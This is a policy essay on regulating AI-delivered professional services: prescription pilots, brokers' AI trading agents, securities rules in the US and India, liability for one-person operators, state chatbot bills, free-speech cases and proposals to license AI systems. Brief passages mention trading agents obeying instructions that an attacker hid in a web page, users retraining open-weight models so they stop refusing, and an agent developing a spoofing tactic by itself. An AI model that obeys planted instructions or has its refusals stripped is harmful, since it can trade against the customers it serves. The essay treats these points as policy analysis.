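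The argument for AI care rests on how many people have no doctor. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic reported that 24 of Utah's 29 counties were short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and that some had no providers at all. It also cited estimates that Americans who don't take their medicines as prescribed cost the health system $100 billion to $300 billion a year. Some of those people cannot afford the drugs or dislike the side effects, and easier renewals would not help them much.

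Whether a pilot does more good than harm depends on what its users would have done without it. Suppose 10,000 people renew a prescription through an AI, and 1,000 of them would otherwise have run out for a month. Suppose also that the AI makes 20 more serious mistakes than doctors would have. The pilot helps overall unless the average mistake does more than 50 times as much harm as a month without the drug, which seems unlikely for most blood-pressure patients. But if all 10,000 could have reached a doctor in time, the pilot prevents no gaps in treatment. Patients then gain convenience and a lower price, but suffer 20 more serious mistakes.

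The same service could therefore be worth having in a rural county with no doctor but hard to justify in Salt Lake City. Utah's agreements do not restrict the pilots to places with shortages, and the main users may be city residents with good phones and mild conditions. The state plans to collect data on how the effects differ between groups of patients. The stakes are lower with acne, because the wrong cream usually causes a rash or wastes a few weeks. Mistaking another condition for acne would be more dangerous, and a patient whose spots didn't clear would eventually have to find a doctor anyway.

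## Trading agents and investment advice

An investor needs a broker to place an order on a stock exchange, but no professional has to approve most trades. An adult with a bank account can buy shares on a hunch, or let an AI agent choose them, without a licence. Anyone who advises others about investments or trades for them as a business generally has to register with a regulator.

The usual reason for requiring investment advisers to register is that they can profit while their clients lose. They can charge a fee whether or not the client makes money, recommend a share that they own and want to sell, or steal the client's money. Registration lets a regulator inspect their records and bar them from the business, but it doesn't guarantee good advice. People who trade badly for themselves mostly lose their own money, and the bans on fraud and market manipulation still apply to them.

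### From newsletters to trading signals

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers those in the business of giving paid advice about securities. The law firm Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) warns that an AI tool generating such advice could trigger the duty to register. Brokers are exempt if their advice is incidental to their main work and they receive no special payment for it.

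Small advisers usually register with a state and larger ones with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An adviser of any size who serves clients only through an interactive website may register with the SEC instead. One person can therefore become a registered adviser, whereas California offers no permit to someone who owns a single robotaxi.

The Act also covers written advice, but it excludes publishers of genuine financial publications with a general and regular circulation. The Supreme Court interpreted that exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's company after his convictions for offences that included taking a client's money. Lowe kept selling investment newsletters to thousands of subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him. The Court ruled for Lowe because his newsletters gave every reader the same commentary, came out on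 a general schedule instead of in response to particular market events, and did not promote shares for someone's private gain. It gave great weight to the lack of any personal relationship with subscribers.

Software that tells people exactly what to do is less like a newspaper. In the 1990s a company run by Anthony Vartuli sold Recurrence, a program that signalled when to buy and sell currency futures. The company told customers to follow the signals without second-guessing them. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the federal appeals court in New York held that the company was a commodity trading adviser and should have registered. Its free-speech defence failed because the signals were meant to trigger a trade, not to inform the customer's judgement. The court considered it irrelevant that a person rather than a computer carried out the instruction.

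*Vartuli* is a limited precedent for requiring registration because, in the same year, the CFTC exempted advisers who neither manage accounts nor tailor their advice. A seller of Recurrence might qualify for that exemption today, though it would still be liable for fraud. Sellers that control customers' trades have a harder time avoiding registration. In 2006 the SEC settled with Weiss Research, which it treated as an unregistered adviser. Weiss published a newsletter and had arranged for brokers to place its recommended trades automatically in subscribers' accounts.

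### What brokers offered in 2026

Public, an American online broker, launched AI agents on 31 March 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Public.com launches AI agents that monitor markets and execute trades automatically* (2026). A customer types an instruction, such as to buy a fund whenever it falls by 3%, and the software turns this into an order. Once the customer confirms the order, the software trades without asking again. FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios* reports the company's assurance that an agent does only what the customer tells it to. Such an agent is similar to the standing orders that brokers have long accepted.

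Robinhood, a larger rival, gives the software more discretion. In May it began letting customers connect agents from other companies, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes a sample request that asks the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry, which leaves the choice of shares to the model. The agent can read data from all of the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in a separate one.

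In September, Robinhood announced agents inside its own app, which need no technical setup. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. According to Robinhood (2026), customers must approve each trade by default but can turn this requirement off. The company also said that customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents since May and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, a count that includes price lookups as well as trades.

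Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, offers both trading agents and investment advice. Since October, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok have been able to trade in customers' accounts, according to Daodu's *Coinbase Now Lets AI Agents Trade in Your Crypto Account* (2026). Coinbase introduced Coinbase Advisor in June for US members of its subscription plan (PYMNTS's *Coinbase Expands App With AI Investment Adviser and Developer Platform*). A separate company, registered with both the SEC and the CFTC, runs Advisor (DIGIT). A Coinbase executive openly called Advisor's output financial advice and said it would tell customers what to buy and sell, according to 何's Taiwanese report, *Coinbase推AI投資顧問服務 協助散戶擬定策略並自動交易* (2026).

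| | Public's agents | Agents connected to Robinhood | Robinhood's own agents | Coinbase Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the AI | Public | A company the customer chooses | Robinhood, using other companies' models | Coinbase |
| Is it advice, according to the firm? | No | No, the decisions are the customer's | No | Yes |
| Who bears a bad trade | The customer | The customer | Unsettled, though Robinhood denies giving advice | The client, unless the adviser breached its duties |

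### Who bears the losses

Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement* makes customers solely responsible for their instructions and for checking that agents carry them out properly. Public accepts no liability for damage arising from what the AI writes. For most other claims, it limits its liability, as far as the law allows, to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, so a customer who used it for free might not recover anything. Customers must also cover Public's costs if their use of an agent leads to a claim against the company.

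Under similar terms, Robinhood (2026) told customers that it does not control, supervise or audit connected agents, and that customers assume the risk. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes one large error, in which a trading bot sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip.

The argument that a connected agent is the customer's own tool has some force, since the customer picks it and could place the trades it suggests by hand. The argument is weaker for the agents in Robinhood's app. Roberts reports that Robinhood compares their suggestions to those a customer might get from the internet or a friend, but a friend does not usually earn money when the customer trades. According to The Information, Robinhood charges no commission on shares and is paid by the trading firms that receive its customers' orders, so more trading generally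 means more revenue.

A registered adviser such as Coinbase's does not guarantee a profit, but Debevoise notes that such an adviser owes clients duties of care and loyalty even if software produces the advice. The Advisers Act also voids any contract term that waives its protections. If Coinbase Advisor put a retired client's savings into one volatile coin, the client could argue that the advice was unsuitable. A customer of Public who did the same through an agent would have already agreed that suitability was their own responsibility.

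### The June letter to the SEC

On 23 June 2026, a group of House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about these products and requested answers by 31 July (Rep. Foster's office, 2026).

The lawmakers first asked whether the SEC had consulted brokers and AI companies before the launches, and whether it had approved any of the launches. They also asked which safeguards it requires, such as limits on funding and order size, transaction logs or a way to dispute trades. Finally, they asked when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser, whether the agent or developer must act in the customer's best interest, and whether a broker is relieved of any of its own duties because the customer brought the agent.

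The lawmakers also asked whether the SEC had studied agents acting on invented information or on instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page. They asked what AI companies may do with customers' financial data, whether similar agents might trade in the same direction, and whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress. They urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal, withdrawn in 2025, on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' software.

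The SEC had published no reply by 13 August, according to the personal blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026). The nearest thing to an answer is SEC chairman Paul Atkins's statement in May that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" (Regulatory Compliance Watch, *SEC Chairman Atkins says firms using AI are responsible for missteps*). That principle easily covers Coinbase Advisor. It is less clear who is responsible when a broker supplies the account, an AI company supplies the model and the customer connects them, because any of the three could be said to have deployed the tool.

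Atkins also raised possible rules on how the definition of a broker applies to trading software, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, has asked firms for their views on AI agents (InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*). Without a rule, the SEC may have to decide who the adviser is one enforcement case at a time, which lawyers writing on LexBlog expect could take years of litigation. They also point out that some offences depend on intent. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order while planning to cancel it, and it is unclear whose intent counts if an agent developed the tactic by itself.

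### India counts orders per second

India has answered some of these questions with rules for individuals. In February 2025 its market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), issued a framework for retail investors who trade by algorithm. Investors may run algorithms they have written themselves, and must register an algorithm with the exchange, through their broker, only if it sends orders faster than a set rate. The exchanges set that rate at ten orders per second for each client on each exchange and market segment.

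An investor may use the same algorithm for a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents, but not for a sister or a friend. Anyone who supplies algorithms to the public needs the exchange's approval and must work through brokers, who handle customers' complaints. A supplier that keeps a strategy's logic secret must also register as a research analyst. Exchanges attach an identifier to algorithmic orders and can shut off an algorithm that malfunctions.

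SEBI first planned to apply the framework from 1 August 2025, then postponed it to 1 October and allowed brokers to phase it in. It has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026.

The speed limit is far higher than most AI agents would need. India's main share-trading session lasts six and a quarter hours, or 22,500 seconds, so an investor could send 225,000 orders a day without reaching the limit. An agent that reads the news for a minute before each trade will never come close. The limit protects exchanges from floods of orders, but it doesn't stop a person from losing their savings on a single order. The family rule does more to separate private use from a service, and officials can check it without judging whether a message was advice.

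### One agent, from one account to a thousand

Suppose Nora sets up an agent that reads company announcements and trades shares with $10,000 of her own money. She needs no registration in the United States, and in India she needs it only if the agent exceeds ten orders per second.

Next she runs it for her husband. American adviser law does not apply to her because she is unpaid and not in the business of advising, though a broker will normally want his written authorization before she trades in his account. India's rule for family members covers him.

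Five friends then ask to join. If Nora helps them for free, she is still probably outside the federal definition of an adviser. If she regularly takes a tenth of their profits, that counts as compensation, and she may have to register with her state. For futures, she is under the CFTC's limit of 15 clients and is exempt as long as she does not hold herself out as an adviser. In India, she could no longer rely on the exemption for her own algorithm, because her friends are outside the family group. Public's agreement is stricter than American law. It limits customers to personal use of its agents and bars them from using the agents to advise others, even for free.

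Finally, Nora sells the strategy to 1,000 subscribers at $20 a month. Her position depends on what they buy:

| What subscribers receive | US securities law | US futures law | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regular newsletter with the same picks for everyone | Probably exempt as a publisher | Probably exempt | Research analyst registration |
| Instant alerts when the agent finds a trade | Uncertain, because the alerts follow market events | Probably exempt if they are the same for everyone | Research analyst registration |
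| Trades placed automatically in their accounts | Adviser registration | Adviser registration | Approval as a provider and a registered strategy |

Subscribers who followed every alert could lose the same amount in all three rows. Treating automatic trades more strictly still makes sense, because a subscriber who has to press a button has a chance to notice an absurd alert. But that protection weakens as people get used to approving whatever the agent suggests.

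Having many subscribers also gives Nora a new way to cheat. If the agent tells 1,000 people to put $2,000 each into a small company whose shares normally trade $5 million a day, their orders will total $2 million, enough to push the price up. Nora could buy shares first, then sell them to her own subscribers at the higher price. Each subscriber might place only one order, so the orders would not exceed India's speed limit. A regulator would have a better chance of detecting the scheme if Nora were registered, because it could inspect her trading records.

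### How individuals do with algorithms

Evidence on individuals who use AI agents is still limited. The Information reported in July that Robinhood's customers were mostly experimenting, some by racing one agent against another, and that it was too early to judge the results.

Individual success stories provide almost no evidence that AI can beat the market. Debevoise mentions a Reddit user whose ChatGPT-run portfolio of very small companies was at first almost 30% ahead of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. By October 2025 it was about 35% behind. If each of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts had an even chance of beating the market each month, about 146 would beat it ten months in a row by luck alone, and their owners would be the most likely to post their results.

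Language models have also traded against each other with real money. In autumn 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six of them $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures. About two weeks later, two had made money and four had lost around 30% or more. Those models are now old, and two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck.

Studies of earlier tools are more informative. Thomas Wiecki and co-authors examined 888 strategies written by users of Quantopian, a website where amateurs built trading algorithms. A strategy's simulated profits on past data barely predicted its later performance. The gap between simulated and later results was larger for users who had run more simulations, as one would expect if they had kept adjusting their strategies until one fitted the past by chance. An AI agent can run thousands of such tests overnight, which would make this mistake easier to make.

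Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi found that an Indian broker's automated portfolio tool helped investors who had held only a few stocks. These investors spread their money more widely, and their returns became less volatile. Investors who were already diversified traded more after adopting the tool and did no better on average.

Frequent trading is expensive even without commissions, because each trade costs part of the gap between buying and selling prices. In a study of 66,465 American households in the 1990s, Brad Barber and Terrance Odean found that those who traded most earned 11.4% a year while the market returned 17.9%. Trading costs have fallen a great deal since then, but an analyst quoted by 何 expects agents to trade 10 to 20 times as much as ordinary retail customers. A customer with $10,000 who trades $2,000 a month at a cost of 0.1% would pay $24 a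 year. Trading 15 times as much through an agent would cost $360, or 3.6% of the account, before any charge for the AI model.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, found that 93% of individuals who traded share futures and options lost money over the three years to March 2024. In the last of those years, nearly all the trading profits of foreign funds and of firms trading their own money came from algorithms. An individual's agent has to compete with the algorithms of these funds and firms. A better model may find profitable trades that people miss, but if millions of customers can use the same model, they will compete away much of the gain.

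### When many agents trade alike

The Democrats' letter warned that agents trained on similar data might make the same trades and amplify a market shock. For example, if 10,000 agents each independently decide to buy or sell $1,000 of a share, their trades mostly cancel out, leaving an imbalance of around $100,000. If just 1,000 of them use the same model and all buy on the same headline, they add $1 million of one-sided demand.

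In August 2007, several professional funds that used similar mathematical strategies sold the same holdings within days and drove each other's losses up. Yet Alain Chaboud and co-authors found that algorithms trading currencies had highly correlated strategies but did not, on average, damage the market as a result. Correlated trading may still be dangerous on a few days, which an average would hide.

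Investors also herd without AI. Barber, Odean and co-authors found that the shares Robinhood's customers bought most intensely each day lost 4.7% relative to expected returns over the next 20 trading days. Agents could reduce this herding if they ignore fashionable shares, or make it worse if their owners all ask for whatever is popular on social media.

For now, the direct risk from Robinhood's agents is probably small, since only about one customer in 200 has one of its 150,000 agent accounts. The risk could grow quickly, because Robinhood's app offers a short list of models to about 29 million people. Regulators would struggle to identify the cause of a sudden market fall. India's identifiers show that an order came from an algorithm, but orders below the speed limit carry only a generic label, which does not reveal that thousands of accounts were relying on the same AI model.

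## Who can be held responsible when the operator is one person

A regulator who traces an unlicensed service to one person may have no penalty that would have deterred them. Fines worked on taxi fleets and brokerage firms partly because those businesses had assets to lose, but someone who runs a service alone with a chatbot may have very few.

### A fine can take only what the operator has

In the simplest model of deterrence, people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. Let *p* be the chance that the regulator catches the operator, *F* the fine, *W* the operator's wealth and *G* the gain from breaking the rule. The fine deters the operator when

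*p* × min(*F*, *W*) > *G*

Here min(*F*, *W*) means the smaller of the two amounts, because a state cannot collect more money than a person has.

Suppose an unlicensed service brings in $20,000, the regulator has a 10% chance of catching the operator, and the fine is $100,000. An operator with $500,000 could pay in full and so expects to lose $10,000. That is less than the gain, so the fine doesn't deter them, but the legislature can fix this by raising it above $200,000. An operator with $50,000 expects to lose only $5,000, and a larger fine wouldn't change that because they have no more money to pay. To deter this operator, the chance of catching them would have to exceed 40%, or about 29% if the state could also seize the $20,000 gain.

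The model leaves out fear of bankruptcy, which may deter an individual from taking risks that a company would accept. But small operators are harder to catch, as the inspector with 1,000 separate taxi owners found, so *p* and *W* tend to fall together.

The operator's wealth also limits penalties that rise with the number of clients. At $10,000 per client, the penalties for five clients would take everything from an operator with $50,000. Another 495 clients would make a complaint more likely but would not increase the amount the state could collect. Compensation is limited in the same way, so a client who loses far more than $50,000 cannot recover the rest. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this "judgment-proof" problem in 1986 and pointed out that people with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance, since it would mostly protect money they don't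 have.

Awkwardly, the model also implies that even a small chance of a fine may deter a volunteer who earns nothing from helping neighbours, while someone with 500 paying clients carries on.

Prison can punish even an operator with little money, and New York can jail people for practising law without a licence. But prosecutors have more urgent cases, and a jury may not want to convict someone for helping a tenant. A court order to stop takes fewer resources than a prosecution, though the operator can reopen under another name, and an operator abroad may ignore it.

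### Third parties who can block the service

When penalties on the wrongdoer fail, a state can put a duty on someone whose cooperation the wrongdoer needs. The American law professor Reinier Kraakman set out the theory in *Gatekeepers* (1986). He argued that such a duty makes sense when ordinary penalties cannot deter the misconduct and the third party has too little reason of its own to prevent it. The third party must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost and stop it reliably, even if wrongdoers look for a more willing supplier.

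One-person AI services often meet the condition about penalties. The others depend on who the gatekeeper is.

| Gatekeeper | What it can see | What it can block | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Conversations and accounts on its own service | Answers, or the whole account | Cannot easily tell whose problem the user is describing; has no control over downloaded models |
| Platform | Bookings, customers and fares | A provider's access to customers | Operators who find clients by word of mouth |
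| Insurer | What applicants declare, and later claims | Cover, and with it any permit that requires cover | Operators who never apply |
| Payment firm | Sums, dates and the stated type of business | Card payments | Free services, cash and false descriptions |
| Court | Papers and the name of the person who filed them | A filing, or further filings by the same person | Contracts, wills and advice that never reach a judge |
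| Pharmacy | The prescription and the prescriber's name | The drug | Diagnosis, and prescriptions that AI issues under a doctor's name |
| Broker | Every order in a customer's account | The trade, or an agent's connection | Customers who place the trades themselves on a tip |

Gatekeepers have the most control over services that require more than words. California can make ride-hailing platforms check and insure drivers because strangers need the app to find a car, and Tesla can switch off a Cybercab remotely. Legal advice and talk therapy don't require a car, drug or trading account that a gatekeeper could withhold. If Rosa, whose website assesses tenants' eviction notices, charged nothing and the tenants filed their own papers, the AI developer might be the only gatekeeper in a position to notice what she was doing.

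Gatekeepers can also block too much. Suppose an AI company earns 50 cents from each conversation about an eviction, and one conversation in 2,000 leads to a $5,000 award against the company. The awards average $2.50 per conversation, so the company would do better to refuse them all, even if the average tenant gains $100 from the advice. A pharmacy has less reason to refuse valid requests, because a valid prescription is fairly easy to recognise and the pharmacy earns money by filling it.

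### What AI companies forbid

AI companies already restrict licensed advice by contract. OpenAI's policy prohibits tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Under Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, businesses that give consumers recommendations on subjects such as law, health care and finance must have a qualified professional review the output and must disclose that they use AI. Either policy would cover Rosa's website.

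The companies could probably enforce these rules better than it first appears. A company may not be able to tell from one conversation whose problem it concerns, but an account that submits 500 eviction notices from 500 addresses plainly belongs to a service. A legal aid office staffed by lawyers would produce the same pattern, so the company would have to ask who was using the account. It would also have to examine conversations in which people describe their illnesses and legal troubles, and a win for Nippon Life against OpenAI could discourage companies from doing so.

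Disclaimers are a weak safeguard. Telling users that they are talking to software helps a company defend itself against a charge of posing as a professional, but it doesn't improve the advice. It may not change what users do either, since a tenant with a hearing on Monday and no lawyer has little else to rely on.

### Models that run without the developer

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone can download and run the model. The developer then has no accounts to close or conversations to examine, and it cannot withdraw a faulty version. A user with some technical skill can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

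Developers can still attach conditions to these open-weight models. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models forbids the unlicensed practice of any profession, including law, medicine and finance, but Meta would seldom learn that someone had broken it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict use.

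If Rosa moved her website to a downloaded model, her tenants might not notice. The company that rented her a server would know she was running a program, but usually not what answers it produced. This is the weakness Kraakman warned about, that a determined operator can switch to another supplier. Strict rules for hosted chatbots could push the least scrupulous operators towards models that nobody monitors.

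Rules for hosted chatbots would still affect most of the advice that the public receives, because most people would sooner open an app than set up a server. The rules would work better against careless services than against dishonest ones. To stop an operator who deliberately avoids them, a state would have to rely on pharmacists, brokers and judges, who can refuse a prescription, an order or a filing regardless of which model produced it.

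### Bills that make the chatbot's owner pay

New York's Senate Bill S7263 would create liability for chatbots across many professions. Its text defines a chatbot's "proprietor" as any person, business, organisation or government body that owns, operates or deploys it (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill S7263A*, 2025). Under the bill's main rule as of March 2026, a proprietor could not let a chatbot give "substantive" responses or advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a human gave them (Yolin, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, 2026). A version from May lists the professions covered, which include medicine, dentistry, pharmacy, nursing, engineering and architecture.

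According to the law firm Dechert (2026), users could sue for their actual losses, and for their legal costs if the violation was wilful. The proprietor would have to tell users clearly that they were dealing with AI, but this notice would not protect it from liability. By contrast, Texas exempts legal software that carries a disclaimer.

The bill excludes developers that only license the underlying technology to others. OpenAI would therefore be liable for what ChatGPT tells New Yorkers directly. But if Rosa built her website on OpenAI's model, she would be the proprietor and OpenAI probably would not. The same would be true if she used a downloaded model. An injured user could therefore sue a defendant with money when a large company serves the public, but a user of a one-person service would be left with a claim against someone who may be unable to pay damages.

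Many state AI laws raise a similar difficulty. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) reports that most of them put duties on businesses that deploy AI, even when another company supplied it. A hospital can insure itself and negotiate terms with its supplier, but Rosa lacks that bargaining power.

Bloomberg Law's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that S7263 goes far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where lawful information ends, though it accepts that a chatbot that invents a bar number is a real problem. The bill's title refers to chatbots "impersonating" professionals, but its main rule would also cover a chatbot that openly says it is software. Supporters can fairly reply that a ban on impersonation would do nothing about bad advice from such a chatbot.

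The bill has stalled. Senators amended it on 26 May 2026 while it was awaiting a Senate vote and sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), which records no vote since. A matching Assembly bill also reached its third reading. Both will lapse when the two-year session closes at the end of December unless legislators act first.

The New Hampshire Senate's *SB 640-FN* (2026) would have applied to operators of any size. It covered "individuals and entities" that provide services requiring a licence from the state's professional licensing office, which does not license lawyers. The penalty would have been $10,000 per violation, and a licensing board could have recovered up to $10,000 more for the cost of its investigation. After a few violations, an operator with $50,000 would have owed more than the state could collect.

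SB 640 would also have barred companies and individuals from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provided it. It defined therapeutic communication broadly enough to include "reassurance, or empathy in response to psychological distress", so offering a general chatbot that comforted a grieving user might have been illegal. Religious counselling and peer support were exempt. The Senate passed the bill on 12 March 2026. A House committee then recommended against it by 11 votes to 1, and the full House rejected it by voice vote on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *SB640-FN* (2026).

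Narrower bills have fared better. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that in one week in spring 2026, Tennessee and Idaho both enacted laws barring chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals. AI companies probably have less reason to fight a law against one kind of false claim in one profession, though two failed bills are too few to establish a pattern.

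### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could override these laws, and President Trump wants it to. In December 2025 he signed an executive order on a national AI policy, which *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes as an attempt to replace a patchwork of state rules. The order also directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every such move since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law.

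The White House followed in March 2026 with a framework that would shield AI developers from lawsuits, and it asked Congress to override state laws on their liability (Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026)). In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026); GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)). Congress has not enacted an override.

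The House draft might not affect a law like S7263, because S7263 governs people who run chatbots, not how companies develop them. It might also not affect older licensing statutes, such as the medical practice law that Pennsylvania is using against Character.AI. The White House framework could change more. If Congress shielded developers while state law still held operators responsible, injured clients of a one-person service would lose the defendant most able to pay them.

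### Free speech and the power to license advice

Advice is speech, so the First Amendment limits how far a state can go in licensing it. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that required crisis pregnancy clinics to give their clients certain statements. The state argued that speech by licensed professionals deserves less protection, but the Supreme Court refused to recognise professional speech as a separate category. It did allow states to require plain factual disclosures in commercial speech, and to regulate conduct in ways that incidentally restrict speech.

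The allowance for conduct matters most for AI because it lets a state license software that issues a prescription, places a trade or drives a car. Licensing a chatbot that only talks is harder, and gatekeepers also have the least control over such chatbots.

*Chiles v. Salazar*, the 2026 ruling on conversion therapy, made it harder to classify talk as conduct. Colorado argued that its ban regulated a treatment. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the counsellor only spoke with clients, and that calling her words a treatment didn't turn them into conduct. The justices contrasted the ban with a rule against outdoor fires, which a city may enforce against someone burning a flag because the rule has nothing to do with the message. NetChoice, a technology industry group, concludes that states can no longer defend limits on AI recommendations as regulation of business conduct.

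That reading goes further than the ruling, because Colorado's law favoured one view over another. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise "a different and more difficult question". Most licensing rules are viewpoint-neutral. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, feared that the decision would impair states' power to regulate medical care at all, according to Law360's *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope*.

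The majority also mentioned two older kinds of law: licensing laws, which traditionally set the qualifications a person needs, and malpractice law, which makes a patient prove an injury. S7263 resembles malpractice law because users could recover only actual losses, although the published descriptions do not mention requiring proof of carelessness. SB 640's fixed penalty required no injury, so New Hampshire would have had to defend it as an ordinary rule about qualifications.

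The rule for legal advice remains unsettled while Upsolve challenges New York's ban on unlicensed advice. The Second Circuit accepted that New York restricts speech but treated the restriction as content-neutral because it depends on the purpose and circumstances of a conversation (opinion reprinted in the *Appendix* (2026) to Upsolve's petition to the Supreme Court). The Manhattan Institute (2026), a conservative think tank, told the justices that *Chiles* probably raised the same issue. The Court declined to hear Upsolve's case on 30 March 2026, one day before it decided *Chiles* (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026)). Upsolve has since appealed against Judge Kaplan's ruling for the state, and Berry and Greenberg filed their brief in that appeal in June.

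Part of Kaplan's reasoning does not carry over to a chatbot. He upheld New York's rule partly because anyone may give individual advice after obtaining a licence. He added that Upsolve's volunteers could qualify for an exemption by completing two semesters of law school and joining an approved programme run by lawyers, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy. A chatbot can do neither, so a rule that only delays volunteers amounts to a ban on software. New York could answer that companies can have lawyers check the chatbot's work, but that would remove most of the savings. Kaplan also accepted that the state could have chosen lighter training requirements. This did not matter under intermediate scrutiny, but it might invalidate the rule under strict scrutiny.

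None of these cases decides whether a chatbot's output is speech. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reports that the first court to face the question was "not prepared" to hold that it is, and that the case then settled. Lyons argues that many chatbot answers are protected, as does TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). A court could reach that result through the user's own right to receive information, without deciding whether software has rights. Even if the output is protected, some lawsuits would still be possible, for instance over a chatbot's false statements that fall outside the First Amendment (Lyons, 2026, *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*). If courts instead decide that the output is not speech, Rosa could have more protection when she reads a chatbot's answer aloud to her neighbour than the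 company whose model wrote it.

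## Ways to redesign the licence

A licence usually keeps skill, contact with the client and the money to cover mistakes together. In a one-person AI service, the model supplies the skill and the operator deals with the client, but the operator may be unable to pay for a mistake. California handled a similar split in ride-hailing by licensing the platform, but many AI services have no platform. Legislators, courts and academics have tried or proposed five other arrangements.

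| Design | Who holds the permission | What is checked | Who pays for harm | Cost to a small operator | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License the AI system | The developer, or whoever deploys it | Exams, a supervised period, yearly retests | The clinic while it supervises, then the developer | Low for a user of a licensed model, very high for anyone licensing their own | Only pilots |
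| Supervised trial | A company, for a limited time | Reported results and complaints | The company | Insurance and regular reports | Legal services in Utah |
| Small permit | The individual | A short test and limits on scale | The individual, who may be uninsured | About $175 for a drone pilot | Drones, home kitchens |
| Certification and insurance | Nobody needs one | Whatever the insurer asks about | The insurer | A premium that rises with risk | English wills, lawyers' insurance in Oregon |
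| Human signature | A doctor, lawyer or other professional | The professional's training | The professional and their insurer | The professional's fee | American foreclosures |

### Licensing the AI system

The FDA approves medical software as a device, which suits a narrow tool from one manufacturer. A general model can do many clinical tasks, and the finished product may combine one company's model with another's fine-tuning and a third's plug-ins. Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, therefore proposed licensing such systems much as states license nurse practitioners, who work within a defined scope and often under supervision.

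Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises a licensing scheme in which an AI would take exams in each skill it was meant to use, then serve a supervised "residency" in an accredited health system. The licence would list its tasks, its patients and its degree of autonomy. Each hospital would still decide what to allow on its own wards, and the AI would take updated tests every year. A board could put it on probation, order a patch or suspend it. Clinicians and their institutions would be liable for high-risk tasks, and developers for lower-risk tasks that the AI did more independently. Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* suggests that a clear division of liability like this would let insurers sell cover for AI.

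In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more detailed version, which Bergman explained in an interview with Penn LDI. The AI would have to match the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. After a supervised period, it might, for example, take patient histories and recommend next steps in a rural clinic, but not prescribe drugs. The licence would last a year or two, developers' fees would fund the regulator, and the federal decision would bind the states.

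The two teams seem to differ over what to license. Under the 2025 proposal, the developer would hold a licence for the base model, according to *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* from CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard. Bergman argues that the risk arises where a clinic deploys the model. The Oxford trial supports Bergman, since chatbots did far better alone than when ordinary users worked with them. But a licence for each deployment costs small operators much more. If a clinic needed a doctor to review 250 cases at $30 each, it would pay $7,500 before it could start. A hospital could easily afford that, but the cost could stop a nurse who wanted to serve one village.

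In the editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the idea of licensing AI like a clinician a clever thought experiment, but say it would be hard to define who is responsible and to find regulators with enough expertise. Disciplining a model would also be harder than disciplining a doctor. Suspending a model used by a million patients could leave all of them without care that day, instead of disrupting one practice, so a board might hesitate to do it even when the evidence was strong. Keeping an older version licensed as a fallback would make the threat of suspension more credible.

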